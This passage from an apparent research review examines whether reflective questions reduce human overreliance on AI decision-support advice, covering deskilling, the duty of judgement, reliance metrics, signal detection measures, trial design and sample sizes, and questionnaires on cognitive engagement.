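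Fear of blame can matter as much as time. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable, but still preferred to use them because this reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A reflective question won't help much if the person already doubts the advice but feels safer following it.

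Some organisations make people write a long justification when they depart from a system's recommendation, but not when they accept it, so accepting is quicker. A reflection machine that asked questions only after a disagreement would have the same effect, because people could avoid the questions by accepting the advice.

### Novices, experts and who decides

The spine clinicians thought novices would benefit most, and de Jong suggests that novices may need room to develop their own reasoning, while experts may find this tedious. But in the medical experiments, reflection helped only when people knew enough to solve the case. A novice who doesn't know why the date of an operation matters may need an explanation instead of a question.

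Experience doesn't reliably protect people from overreliance. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced readers did worst when the advice was wrong. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experts may therefore need questions about what the system hasn't mentioned, even if they can judge its advice without help.

De Jong raises, but doesn't answer, the question of who decides which users get prompts. If the system decides, it must assess each person's competence, and professionals lose some control over their own development. If the organisation decides, a prompt may look like a judgement that someone isn't good enough. If professionals decide for themselves, those who trust the system most or overestimate their own judgement may be the first to turn the prompts off.

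Choosing questions by case instead of by person would avoid much of this. For example, every loan officer whose applicant has had an unusual drop in income could receive the same question, regardless of the officer's experience. Experts would sometimes see a question they didn't need, but nobody would have to rate each officer's competence.

### Could the questions weaken skill?

De Jong's most serious worry is that reflective questions could themselves cause deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, because people may come to reflect only when a system prompts them. A doctor who relies on these prompts to consider whether something is missing may stop doing so without them. If the hospital then changes its software, the doctor is left with neither the advice nor the habit of checking their own reasoning.

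The concern about losing skill is reasonable because AI advice may have this effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues on the risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. But this is evidence about advice rather than questions, which at least require some practice in reasoning.

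The few studies that followed people over time offer mild evidence against de Jong's worry. After Kang's actors stopped using the tool, they tended to report recalling its style of questioning or asking themselves similar questions (an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale). Kang concludes that the tool created a lasting habit rather than dependence, but a self-rating only slightly above the midpoint, after a two-week study, is too weak to support that conclusion. *Actor's Note* (2026), the full paper on the tool, also describes the tool as a way to explore the idea, not a finished solution.

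Penda's clinicians provide better evidence because the software recorded what they did. The share of visits in which the software's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned to avoid problems before an alert appeared. But they knew the software was checking them and Penda was tracking their results. Some may also have learned what to write in the record to avoid a red alert. The figures don't show how they would have worked after losing the software.

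Other studies have found no lasting effect in either direction. BIT's reflective chatbot left no measurable habit, and residents who had learned deliberate reflection did not use it more on later cases. This doesn't support de Jong's worry that the prompts leave people worse at reflecting than they would have been without them. Testing that would require a comparison group that used the same DSS without questions for months, after which both groups would work alone. If the advice erodes skill and the questions only slow the loss, doctors could get worse over time and still be better off with the questions.

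### Is judgement owed for its own sake?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a machine can be wrong for reasons other than the mistakes it causes. They imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a spot on a patient's lung as harmless. The radiologist sees that the spot has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both warning signs, but trusts the system more than their own judgement and sends the patient home.

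Jovchevski and colleagues think the radiologist has failed in a duty to exercise judgement. High-stakes decisions involve a person so that somebody weighs the reasons in the case at hand and can answer for the result. The fact that the system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but doesn't address the spiky edges. They even consider a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake by a fully automatic system.

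Reflective questions could be worth having even if they don't make decisions more accurate. A radiologist who is asked about the edges of a spot on a scan, finds a good explanation for them and sends the patient home may have made the same decision she would have made without the question, but she now takes responsibility for the reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines for this purpose, though they accept that people may answer the questions as a formality. To prevent this, they propose requiring detailed answers and asking unpredictable follow-up questions, which would take more time and effort.

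The claim that people are unlikely to defer to a reflection machine, because it asks questions and doesn't state facts, is too optimistic. The back-pain prototype displays facts beside most of its questions, and a notice about luggage was enough to make a police officer search someone.

The opposing view is that the patient is owed the better outcome. Suppose the system is right about 95 of every 100 such spots, and radiologists who reflect overrule it often enough to be right about only 92. Three more patients would receive a wrong diagnosis so that radiologists could exercise their judgement. Those patients could fairly reply that the duty was owed to them, and that they would rather have had the right diagnosis. Reflection also takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

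A system's reliability can also be a good reason to accept its answer in an individual case. Doctors trust a blood test over their own impression because the test is usually right, and nobody thinks they have abandoned their judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check, and that human intervention might then even be undesirable. They object to deference in the face of contrary evidence. But most difficult cases contain some contrary evidence, and the system may already have taken it into account.

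Their argument also draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics say that a machine can't respect the dignity of the people it kills. Unlike a military target, a patient can choose to rely on the machine.

The opposing view is more convincing where a decision has a correct answer and the system is demonstrably better at finding it. The duty to exercise judgement matters more where the person affected is owed reasons they can challenge. The caterer can dispute a claim about last year's income, but the statement that the system is usually right gives them little to challenge. The duty also matters more where the choice depends on what someone values, such as when a patient must weigh the risks of back surgery against a long rehabilitation programme. A question that leads the clinician to discuss this with the patient may be worth a few minutes even if the treatment succeeds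 no more often.

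## How can decisions show whether overreliance has fallen?

A question that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, then check whether decisions improved overall. Researchers disagree about how to count these mistakes, and the method they choose can make overreliance in the same experiment look very common or very rare.

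### Measures with and without a first answer

The simplest measures need only the advice, the final decision and the right answer:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

accuracy = right decisions ÷ all decisions

The overreliance rate includes mistakes that people would have made without any advice. A group that works without advice can show how many. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), people did visual searches with and without cues displayed on a headset. They made errors in about 30% of searches without cues and in 60% when an icon cue was wrong, so roughly half of those errors came from the cue. When a cue pointed to the wrong location, the error rate was about 92%, and about two-thirds of the errors came from the cue.

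Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before showing the advice, and count how often they change it:

switching rate = first answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice

This doesn't show whether the switches were good or bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

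relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%, but neither means much alone, as their own experiment shows. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. Those who received no explanations kept 72% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong, but they also kept 70% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates show that people were mostly reluctant to change their minds. Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05) without significantly changing relative self-reliance, which is a modest sign of better judgement.

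Both ratios exclude cases in which the person's first answer agrees with the advice, because someone who gives the same answer twice may not have relied on the advice at all. This is reasonable, but it leaves out one way in which questions could help. A loan officer may be inclined to refuse the caterer, see that the system agrees, and stop checking. A question about the caterer's current income could still correct this mistake, but the correction would not change either ratio.

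### One experiment, four rates

Participants in the experiment on meals and blood sugar received wrong advice 486 times. The published counts give at least four overreliance rates, depending on how overreliance is defined.

| What counts as overreliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 358 ÷ 486 | 74% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice, out of all right first answers followed by wrong advice | 94 ÷ 203 | 46% |
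| The same switches, out of all first answers that differed from the advice | 94 ÷ 684 | 14% |
| The same switches, out of all decisions | 94 ÷ 2,160 | 4% |

The first rate is high mainly because in 264 cases participants had already chosen the wrong meal and the system's advice matched their choice. The second is 100% minus relative self-reliance, and it best shows how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a right answer. The third and fourth rates fall as the system becomes more accurate because people receive less wrong advice, even if they respond to it as before.

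The third formula appears in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. The experiments used three ways of classifying the same behaviour. Ten used the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies behaviour by whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The table leaves out the rare cases in which someone ends up with an answer that neither they nor the system first gave.

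| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
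| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The third row is the oddest because a person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows appropriate reliance under one scheme and overreliance under another.

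Other studies measure overreliance differently, so comparing numbers across studies makes little sense. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts a case as automation bias when someone drops their first answer to follow wrong advice, and reports rates of 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy and 9.0% for the general public. The first Pakistani trial used the gap between the groups' reasoning scores instead of a rate of acceptance. A larger gap indicates stronger automation bias, according to Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

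The review also found that researchers pay less attention to underreliance. Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported an overreliance rate, but only eight reported an underreliance rate. Buçinca and colleagues' test of cognitive forcing is one of the five that reported only the overreliance rate. Such an experiment can show that people accepted bad advice less often, but not whether they became better at recognising it.

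### More sceptical or more discerning?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to tell the difference. It separates how well people distinguish right advice from wrong from how willing they are to accept advice in general. The hit rate is the share of right advice that they accept, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Two scores follow from these:

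sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A sensitivity of 0 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive criterion means they lean towards rejecting it.

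Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Suppose also that reflective questions reduce doctors' acceptance of its wrong advice from 60% to 40%, but also reduce their acceptance of its right advice from 95% to 88%. Assume that doctors who reject wrong advice find the right diagnosis half the time, while those who reject right advice always get the diagnosis wrong.

Without questions, the doctors accept 85.5 of the 90 right recommendations. They reject four of the ten wrong ones and find the right diagnosis in two of those cases, so they are right in 87.5 cases out of 100. With questions, they accept 79.2 of the right recommendations, reject six of the wrong ones and find the right diagnosis in three of those cases, so they are right in 82.2 cases.

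| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 40% |
| Underreliance rate | 5% | 12% |
| Share of all advice accepted | 91.5% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Sensitivity | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Criterion | −0.95 | −0.46 |

These questions would look like a great success in a study that measured only overreliance, although the doctors now make more mistakes. The doctors' criterion has shifted by about half a standard deviation towards rejecting advice, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell good advice from bad) has hardly changed.

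The figures are invented, but Buçinca and colleagues found a similar exchange when they held advice back.

Researchers can calculate sensitivity from all final decisions, which requires no first answer, or only from cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. In the meal experiment, sensitivity was 0.19 across all decisions but −0.12 across those cases alone. The first figure is higher because it also reflects what people already knew. Someone who knows which meal is better will accept right advice and reject wrong advice without judging the advice.

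*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used the second version on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and took too little advice overall. For people who have already formed a view, a question that encourages doubt about the AI may therefore address the smaller problem, overreliance.

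Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the person and the AI answered separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. The calculated accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary AI advice. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. Sensitivity was therefore about 0.5, hardly better than before. Most of the gain came from agreeing with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall with little or no change in discernment.

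### How much reliance is too much?

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance across a whole set of decisions, as accepting a larger share of the advice than is correct. Accepting a smaller share is underreliance. On this definition, the doctors in the example move from slight overreliance (they accepted 91.5% of the advice, and 90% was correct) to underreliance (they accepted 83.2%).

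A person can accept the right number of recommendations but still accept the wrong ones. If a system is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person accepts seven recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If they choose the seven at random, it will be 58% on average.

Matching people's acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy can be a misleading target, as one of the experiments that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse shows. An AI that was right 57.1% of the time gave advice on a yes-or-no task, and people who saw no explanations accepted 59.6% of it. Explanations that highlighted gendered features lowered acceptance to 56.5%, close to the AI's accuracy, but the accuracy of people's decisions also fell, from 59.5% to 58.0%.

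Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the amount of reliance from its quality by asking what each costs. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and always chooses the answer that is more likely to be right. They then calculate two losses:

reliance loss = ideal score − ideal score at the person's rate of siding with the AI

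discrimination loss = ideal score at that rate − the person's actual score

To make experiments comparable, they divide both by how much the ideal decision-maker improves on the person alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

Guo and colleagues applied this to a 2021 experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did side with the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Siding with it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. Someone more sceptical who still couldn't tell which advice was wrong would have done hardly any better.

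The main calculation overestimates this second loss because it effectively gives the ideal decision-maker the outcome of each case. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusion.

Their method also helps researchers choose a task. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. Reflective questions could not have helped much in that experiment, so a fair test needs people who have, or can find, information the system lacks.

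### Accurate systems leave less room for doubt

Whether more scepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Questions raise accuracy if

(1 − p) × W × q > p × R

where p is the share of advice that is right, W is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, R is the fall in acceptance of right advice, and q is the chance that a person who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer. In the example, W is 20 percentage points, R is 7 and q is one half. The questions therefore help only if the system is right less than about 59% of the time. With just two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one automatically gets the right one, and the limit rises to 74%. Few hospitals would buy a system that bad.

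The formula also shows how selective users' doubt must be. With a system that is right 90% of the time, a 20-point fall in overreliance is worthwhile only if acceptance of right advice falls by less than 1.1 points. At 99%, the limit is 0.1 points. Users of more accurate systems therefore have a greater need for questions that help them recognise errors, because general suspicion leads them to reject more good advice. Questions that improve decisions with a system that errs in one case in four may worsen them with a more accurate system, even if people react to the questions in the same way.

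Asking questions only about advice flagged as doubtful would help if the flags were accurate enough. If people reacted to flagged advice as they do in the example, at least 41% of it would have to be wrong for the questions to make their decisions more accurate.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, although some often do more harm than others. For every 100 cases in the example, the questions prevent doctors from accepting two wrong recommendations but cause 7.3 other errors. The questions would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation did about four times as much harm as one of the other errors. That could be true if the system's mistakes are missed cancers and the doctors' mistakes are unnecessary biopsies.

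Experiments have found that explanations can involve a trade-off between taking right advice and resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took more right advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features. But people who saw examples were less likely than people who saw no explanation to keep a right answer when given wrong advice. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite pattern in an image-classification task with 126 people. Explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at resisting wrong advice but worse at taking right advice.

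A combined score can hide such patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

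### What a convincing trial would compare

A trial of reflective questions could randomly assign loan officers to five groups, which would see different things after the system's recommendation.

| Group | What the officer sees next | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No question | Nothing | Shows how officers normally treat the advice |
| General question | "Are you sure?" | Shows whether any prompt to reconsider is enough |
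| Delay | A waiting screen | Shows the effect of extra time |
| Statement | "Last year's income may not reflect what the applicant earns now." | Shows the effect of the information |
| Reflective question | "Does last year's income reflect what the applicant earns now?" | Shows the effect of having to answer |

If the reflective question does no better than the statement, designers could display the information instead of asking the question. To make the delay fair, the software could give each officer in the delay group as much time as an officer in the last group had just spent on the same case.

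The questions must come from the same method in every case, whether the advice is right or wrong. If every planted error concerned income and so did every question, the trial would show only that hints work. Questions selected without information about where the error is will often miss it, and the results should include those cases.

The trial should not ask officers for an answer before they see the advice, because deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing and would change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their first guess, and that many real decisions don't include one. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer. Most of the evidence on appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had already thought about the case, which users of a decision-support system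 often haven't done.

A sixth group that decides the same cases without advice would avoid this problem. Berger and colleagues used such groups to estimate how often people adopt advice they would otherwise have disagreed with:

adoption rate = (share choosing the advised answer with advice − share choosing it without advice) ÷ share not choosing it without advice

If 40% of officers would refuse the caterer's loan without advice and 70% refuse it with advice, then the advice changed the decisions of 30 officers in every 100. That is half of the 60 who would otherwise have approved the loan. This comparison can't show which officers changed their minds, but it doesn't alter how they work.

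### Planted errors and weeks of use

To know which advice is wrong, researchers usually plant errors or select cases in which the system fails. They often use far more errors than a real system would make. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. In Qazi and colleagues' trial of warning lights, three of the six cases contained errors.

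Planting errors frequently saves time, but it may also make people more cautious. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) set out to test the predictions that people use an AI less after seeing more errors and that errors on easy tasks discourage use more than errors on hard ones. It cites earlier research in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed on tasks described as easy. Planted errors should therefore be about as common, and about as hard to spot, as the system's real ones.

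Researchers can't give real patients or loan applicants deliberately bad advice. They could mix old cases with known outcomes into the normal workload and discard the decisions made on those cases. Staff would have to know in advance that some cases were tests, but not which ones.

The trial should last for weeks, because officers may stop reading the questions once the novelty wears off. It should end with a period in which everyone uses the system without the questions, to show whether officers who had them now reflect out of habit or still depend on being asked.

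A study should also involve people who make such decisions for a living. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review recruited laypeople or paid online workers, who may not know enough to recognise an error and who lose little if they miss one.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish the measures they will use, including reliance rates and accuracy. They should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including officers who start skipping the questions, so that dropouts don't distort the comparison.

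### How many decisions would it take?

A realistic error rate makes the trial very large, because only wrong advice provides information about overreliance. To detect a fall in the overreliance rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly this many decisions with wrong advice:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two numbers correspond to the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the formula gives about 385 decisions with wrong advice per group, so the total number of decisions needed depends on how often the system is wrong.

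| Share of advice that is wrong | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 770 |
| 20% | 1,925 |
| 10% | 3,850 |
| 5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 38,500 |

These totals assume that every decision is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, a careless officer will accept more wrong recommendations than a careful one. To allow for this, researchers multiply each total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wrong recommendations each person receives and r is the correlation between one person's decisions.

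If each officer makes ten test decisions a day for four weeks, ten of the 200 recommendations will be wrong at a 5% error rate. With a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 74 officers and 14,800 decisions. Five groups need 370 officers and 74,000 decisions, which would be difficult for a research team but manageable for a large bank.

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, 72 physicians each saw three flawed cases, giving about 108 decisions with wrong advice per group. That was enough to find a difference in reasoning scores, but a trial of that size would usually miss a ten-percentage-point fall in overreliance. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes only about 95 such decisions per group, before allowing for repeated decisions by the same person.

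When people make only a few decisions, luck can also make them look more useful than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who randomly accepts seven of ten recommendations, from a system that is right in seven of the ten, has an 18% chance of beating the system.

Even the large trial would leave open the most important question, which is whether officers made better decisions, though it could show that they accepted fewer wrong recommendations. At a 5% error rate, a ten-point fall in overreliance raises accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points if half of the officers who reject wrong advice find the right answer. A fall of 0.26 points in the acceptance of right advice would cancel this gain. With about 14,000 right recommendations per group and an acceptance rate of 95%, the trial could measure that fall only to within about half a point, and less precisely after allowing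 for repeated decisions.

Studying more decisions would help, but aiming for a larger effect would help more. A method of asking questions that is worth the officers' time should prevent far more than one in six accepted errors. Researchers could also report how accuracy would change at several error rates, so that a bank could look up the result for a system like its own.

### Decisions without a known right answer

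All these measures require knowing which advice was right, and so does the common definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses. But often, as with refused loans, nobody ever learns the right answer. A patient who has surgery, for example, can't also find out how rehabilitation would have gone.

A known outcome can also mislead. If the caterer's true risk of default is 8%, approving the loan is right under the bank's rules, even if the caterer later defaults. Guo and colleagues' approach handles this better because it compares choices by their expected result. But it still needs many similar cases with known outcomes to estimate the risk, and a bank knows the outcomes only of loans it approved.

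Researchers can avoid the problem by planting an error in the information behind the advice. They could take an accurate file, replace the applicant's current income with an old figure, and leave evidence of the current income in the bank statements. They would then know that the advice rested on a false figure, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. They would count how many officers find and correct the error. This count is a weaker measure of the quality of the final decision, but it tests whether a reflective question does what it is supposed to do.

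Researchers can also check the advice against the judgments of a panel of experts who work separately and don't know what the system recommended. Cases on which the experts disagree are poor measures of overreliance, since accepting the advice may be as reasonable as rejecting it. Dropping those cases makes the results clearer but also removes the decisions in which people may most need to reflect.

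Some decisions depend on what a person values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer and cites research in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent. Raees and Papangelis raise a similar problem with generative AI, whose output can be partly right or more useful to one person than to another.

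In such cases, researchers can still measure how much the advice influences people. They could describe the same imaginary patient to everyone, recommend surgery to half of them and rehabilitation to the other half:

influence = share choosing surgery when the system recommends it − share choosing surgery when the system recommends rehabilitation

If 70% choose surgery in the first group and 40% in the second, the advice's influence is 30 percentage points. If questions reduced this to 15 points, people would be relying more on their own views and less on which recommendation they happened to receive. That seems desirable when the choice depends on personal values. When it depends on medical facts on which the system is more reliable, the same result could mean that people have begun to ignore good advice.

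## How can one tell whether the decision-maker has thought?

Counting errors over many cases can show which of two loan officers decides better, but not whether either of them thought about a given case, or whether a reflective question made them think. An officer who accepts every recommendation unread is right whenever the system is right, and a colleague who phones the applicant, studies the accounts and overrules the system for good reasons may still be wrong.

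Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, want researchers to measure the decision-maker's thinking as well as the result. They consider a decision good if the person can give their own justified reasons for it. Measuring the thinking would also help when nobody learns the right answer. It might also reveal harm that doesn't show in the results, since de Jong points out that measures of trust and reliance may not show whether people are losing the ability to reason independently.

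Their definition is too lenient on well-argued mistakes, because a patient who has had the wrong operation is harmed however good the reasons for it were. But if a question fails to reduce overreliance, process measures could at least show whether people ignored it or thought about it and still missed the error.

### A scale built from other scales

Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a questionnaire that people could fill in after using any DSS, because questionnaires are cheap and easy to use. They looked for existing scales on cognitive engagement and related qualities, such as reflection and confidence, and kept seven that were public and general enough to adapt. The table gives one item from each.

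| Scale (number of items) | Original purpose | Original item | Adapted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workflow Reflective Thinking Questionnaire (14) | Reflection while working with AI | "I was critical or sceptical of the AI suggestions." | The DSS helped me to "evaluate the recommendation" |
| Cognitive Engagement with Technology (10) | How students use technology to learn | How often they use it to "assess the quality of an online source" | The DSS helped me to "assess the quality of a recommendation/prediction" |
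| Cognitive Strategy Use and Motivation (41) | Deep and shallow study habits | "I compared and contrasted different concepts." | The DSS helped me to "compare and contrast different options" |
| Decision Self-Efficacy (11) | Patients' confidence in making a choice | Confident that I can "get the facts about the medication choices available to me" | Confident that I "understand each DSS recommendation" |
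| DelibeRATE (9) | Patients' readiness to choose an operation | "I can judge which option is better for me." | The same, with "the affected person" as an alternative to "me" |
| Groningen Reflection Ability Scale (23) | Medical students' reflection on themselves | "I reject different ways of thinking." | The DSS helped me to "consider different ways of thinking/solutions" |
| Sense of Agency (13) | Belief in one's control over one's actions | "I am in full control of what I do." | "I feel in control of the decision." |

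Developing a scale normally takes three phases. Researchers first collect possible items, then test how people understand them and drop the weaker ones, and finally check that the scale gives consistent scores and measures what it should. Fischer and Schraffenberger attempted only the first phase and present the result as a starting point. Nobody appears to have completed the other two since.

### Being helped to think and thinking

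Fifteen of the 24 adapted items begin with "The DSS helped me to". The other nine are mostly about confidence, knowledge and control. None is simply about whether the person checked the advice.

A doctor who spots an error in the advice from her own knowledge would disagree that the system had helped her evaluate it, so her score would be low. A colleague who read a fluent explanation and accepted the same wrong advice might feel that the system had helped a great deal. Fischer and Schraffenberger distinguish "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation" from "I evaluated the machine recommendation". They think a scale would have to cover both, but they favour the first wording because people need some means of evaluating advice, which the system should ideally provide. That makes sense for rating a system's design, but the second wording comes closer to measuring whether the person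 has thought.

The adaptation also lost some useful content. "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" became an item about whether the system helped the person explore alternative solutions. The original item describes almost exactly what someone must do to avoid overreliance, whereas a person can explore alternatives without doubting the advice. The adaptation also dropped the Groningen item about rejecting different ways of thinking, with which a reflective person should disagree. The adapted list therefore has no items that expose people who tick "agree" to every item.

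Items about confidence are also a problem, because overconfident people score high on them and are the least likely to check. Fischer and Schraffenberger suggest balancing these items with others about reflection and alternatives. But if researchers add all the scores together, a confident, careless doctor could get the same total as a careful, doubtful one, so it would be better to report confidence separately.

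People can also guess which answers the researchers want. Few doctors will admit on a form that they accepted a treatment recommendation without evaluating it. This matters most when researchers compare a group that received reflective questions with one that did not, because the questions show the first group what the study is about and make the desired answer more obvious.

### The questionnaire on AI workflows

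The first scale in the table comes from *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether short critiques of an AI's suggestions make people more critical. The researchers had planned to use an established 16-item questionnaire on reflective thinking, but people in early trials struggled to relate it to what they had just done. The researchers therefore wrote 14 new items about working with AI, such as "I checked the AI suggestions for errors". Because these items record what people believe they did, they suit the study of overreliance better than most of the adapted items.

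In the experiment, 24 people used an AI tool to draw up a shortlist of charity grants or films, and half of them saw the critiques. The median score on the new questionnaire was 3.68 out of 5 with critiques and 3.79 without, not a significant difference. The groups differed significantly on only one item, which was about considering that the AI could be wrong. People who had seen the critiques agreed with it *less* (an average of 3.08 against 4.08, p = 0.039).

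Drosos and colleagues suspect that people relied on the critiques to find the problems for them. The critiques group also agreed more strongly that the system "provides security", which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the critiques may have changed people's standards, so that someone who had just read several sharp objections felt less critical by comparison. The result could also be due to chance, since with 14 independent items and no real effect, at least one difference would look significant 51% of the time.

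No one appears to have validated the questionnaire since. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), a study of essay writing, stated that no validated questionnaire on cognitive engagement with AI tools existed, and used four new items about things such as effort and attention. Participants answered these consistently, but that shows only that the items measure the same thing, since people who wanted to seem conscientious would also have answered consistently.

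### How well do people judge themselves?

Even honest answers may be wrong. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test. In the second of their two studies, 245 people had to consult ChatGPT-4o about every problem and 207 worked without AI. The researchers promised everyone extra money for accurately estimating how many they got right.

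| | Right answers | Estimated right answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People using AI gave better answers, but they overestimated their performance by about as much as people without it. In the first study, AI appeared to roughly double this bias, but the comparison group came from earlier research, so the second study is the better test. People using ChatGPT were also almost as confident about their wrong answers (83 out of 100) as about their right ones (86).

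These people estimated how well they had done, not how hard they had thought, so the result doesn't show that they would misreport their effort. But several items in the proposed scale are about whether people understood the advice well enough to decide, and someone who is 83% sure of a wrong answer will probably agree that they understood it.

Researchers can't rely on a questionnaire to compare groups, because the error in people's self-ratings varies. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, people with more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group underestimated its score, by between 0.5 and 0.9 questions on average. Reflective questions could also change the error by making people feel more thoughtful without making them check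 more, as the medical trial of a tool to slow doctors down suggests.

### Watching what people do

Decision time is the easiest alternative to measure, because software can record it without asking the decision-maker anything. But a decision may be slow because the phone rang, or quick because the decision-maker is an expert. Answering reflective questions also takes time, so a group that gets them will nearly always look more engaged than a group that doesn't. Researchers should at least subtract the time people spend on the questions.

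Records of what people open are more informative. A loan officer who never opens the caterer's bank statements can't have found the current income there. But an officer can open the statements without reading them, and the records won't show whether the officer phoned the caterer instead.

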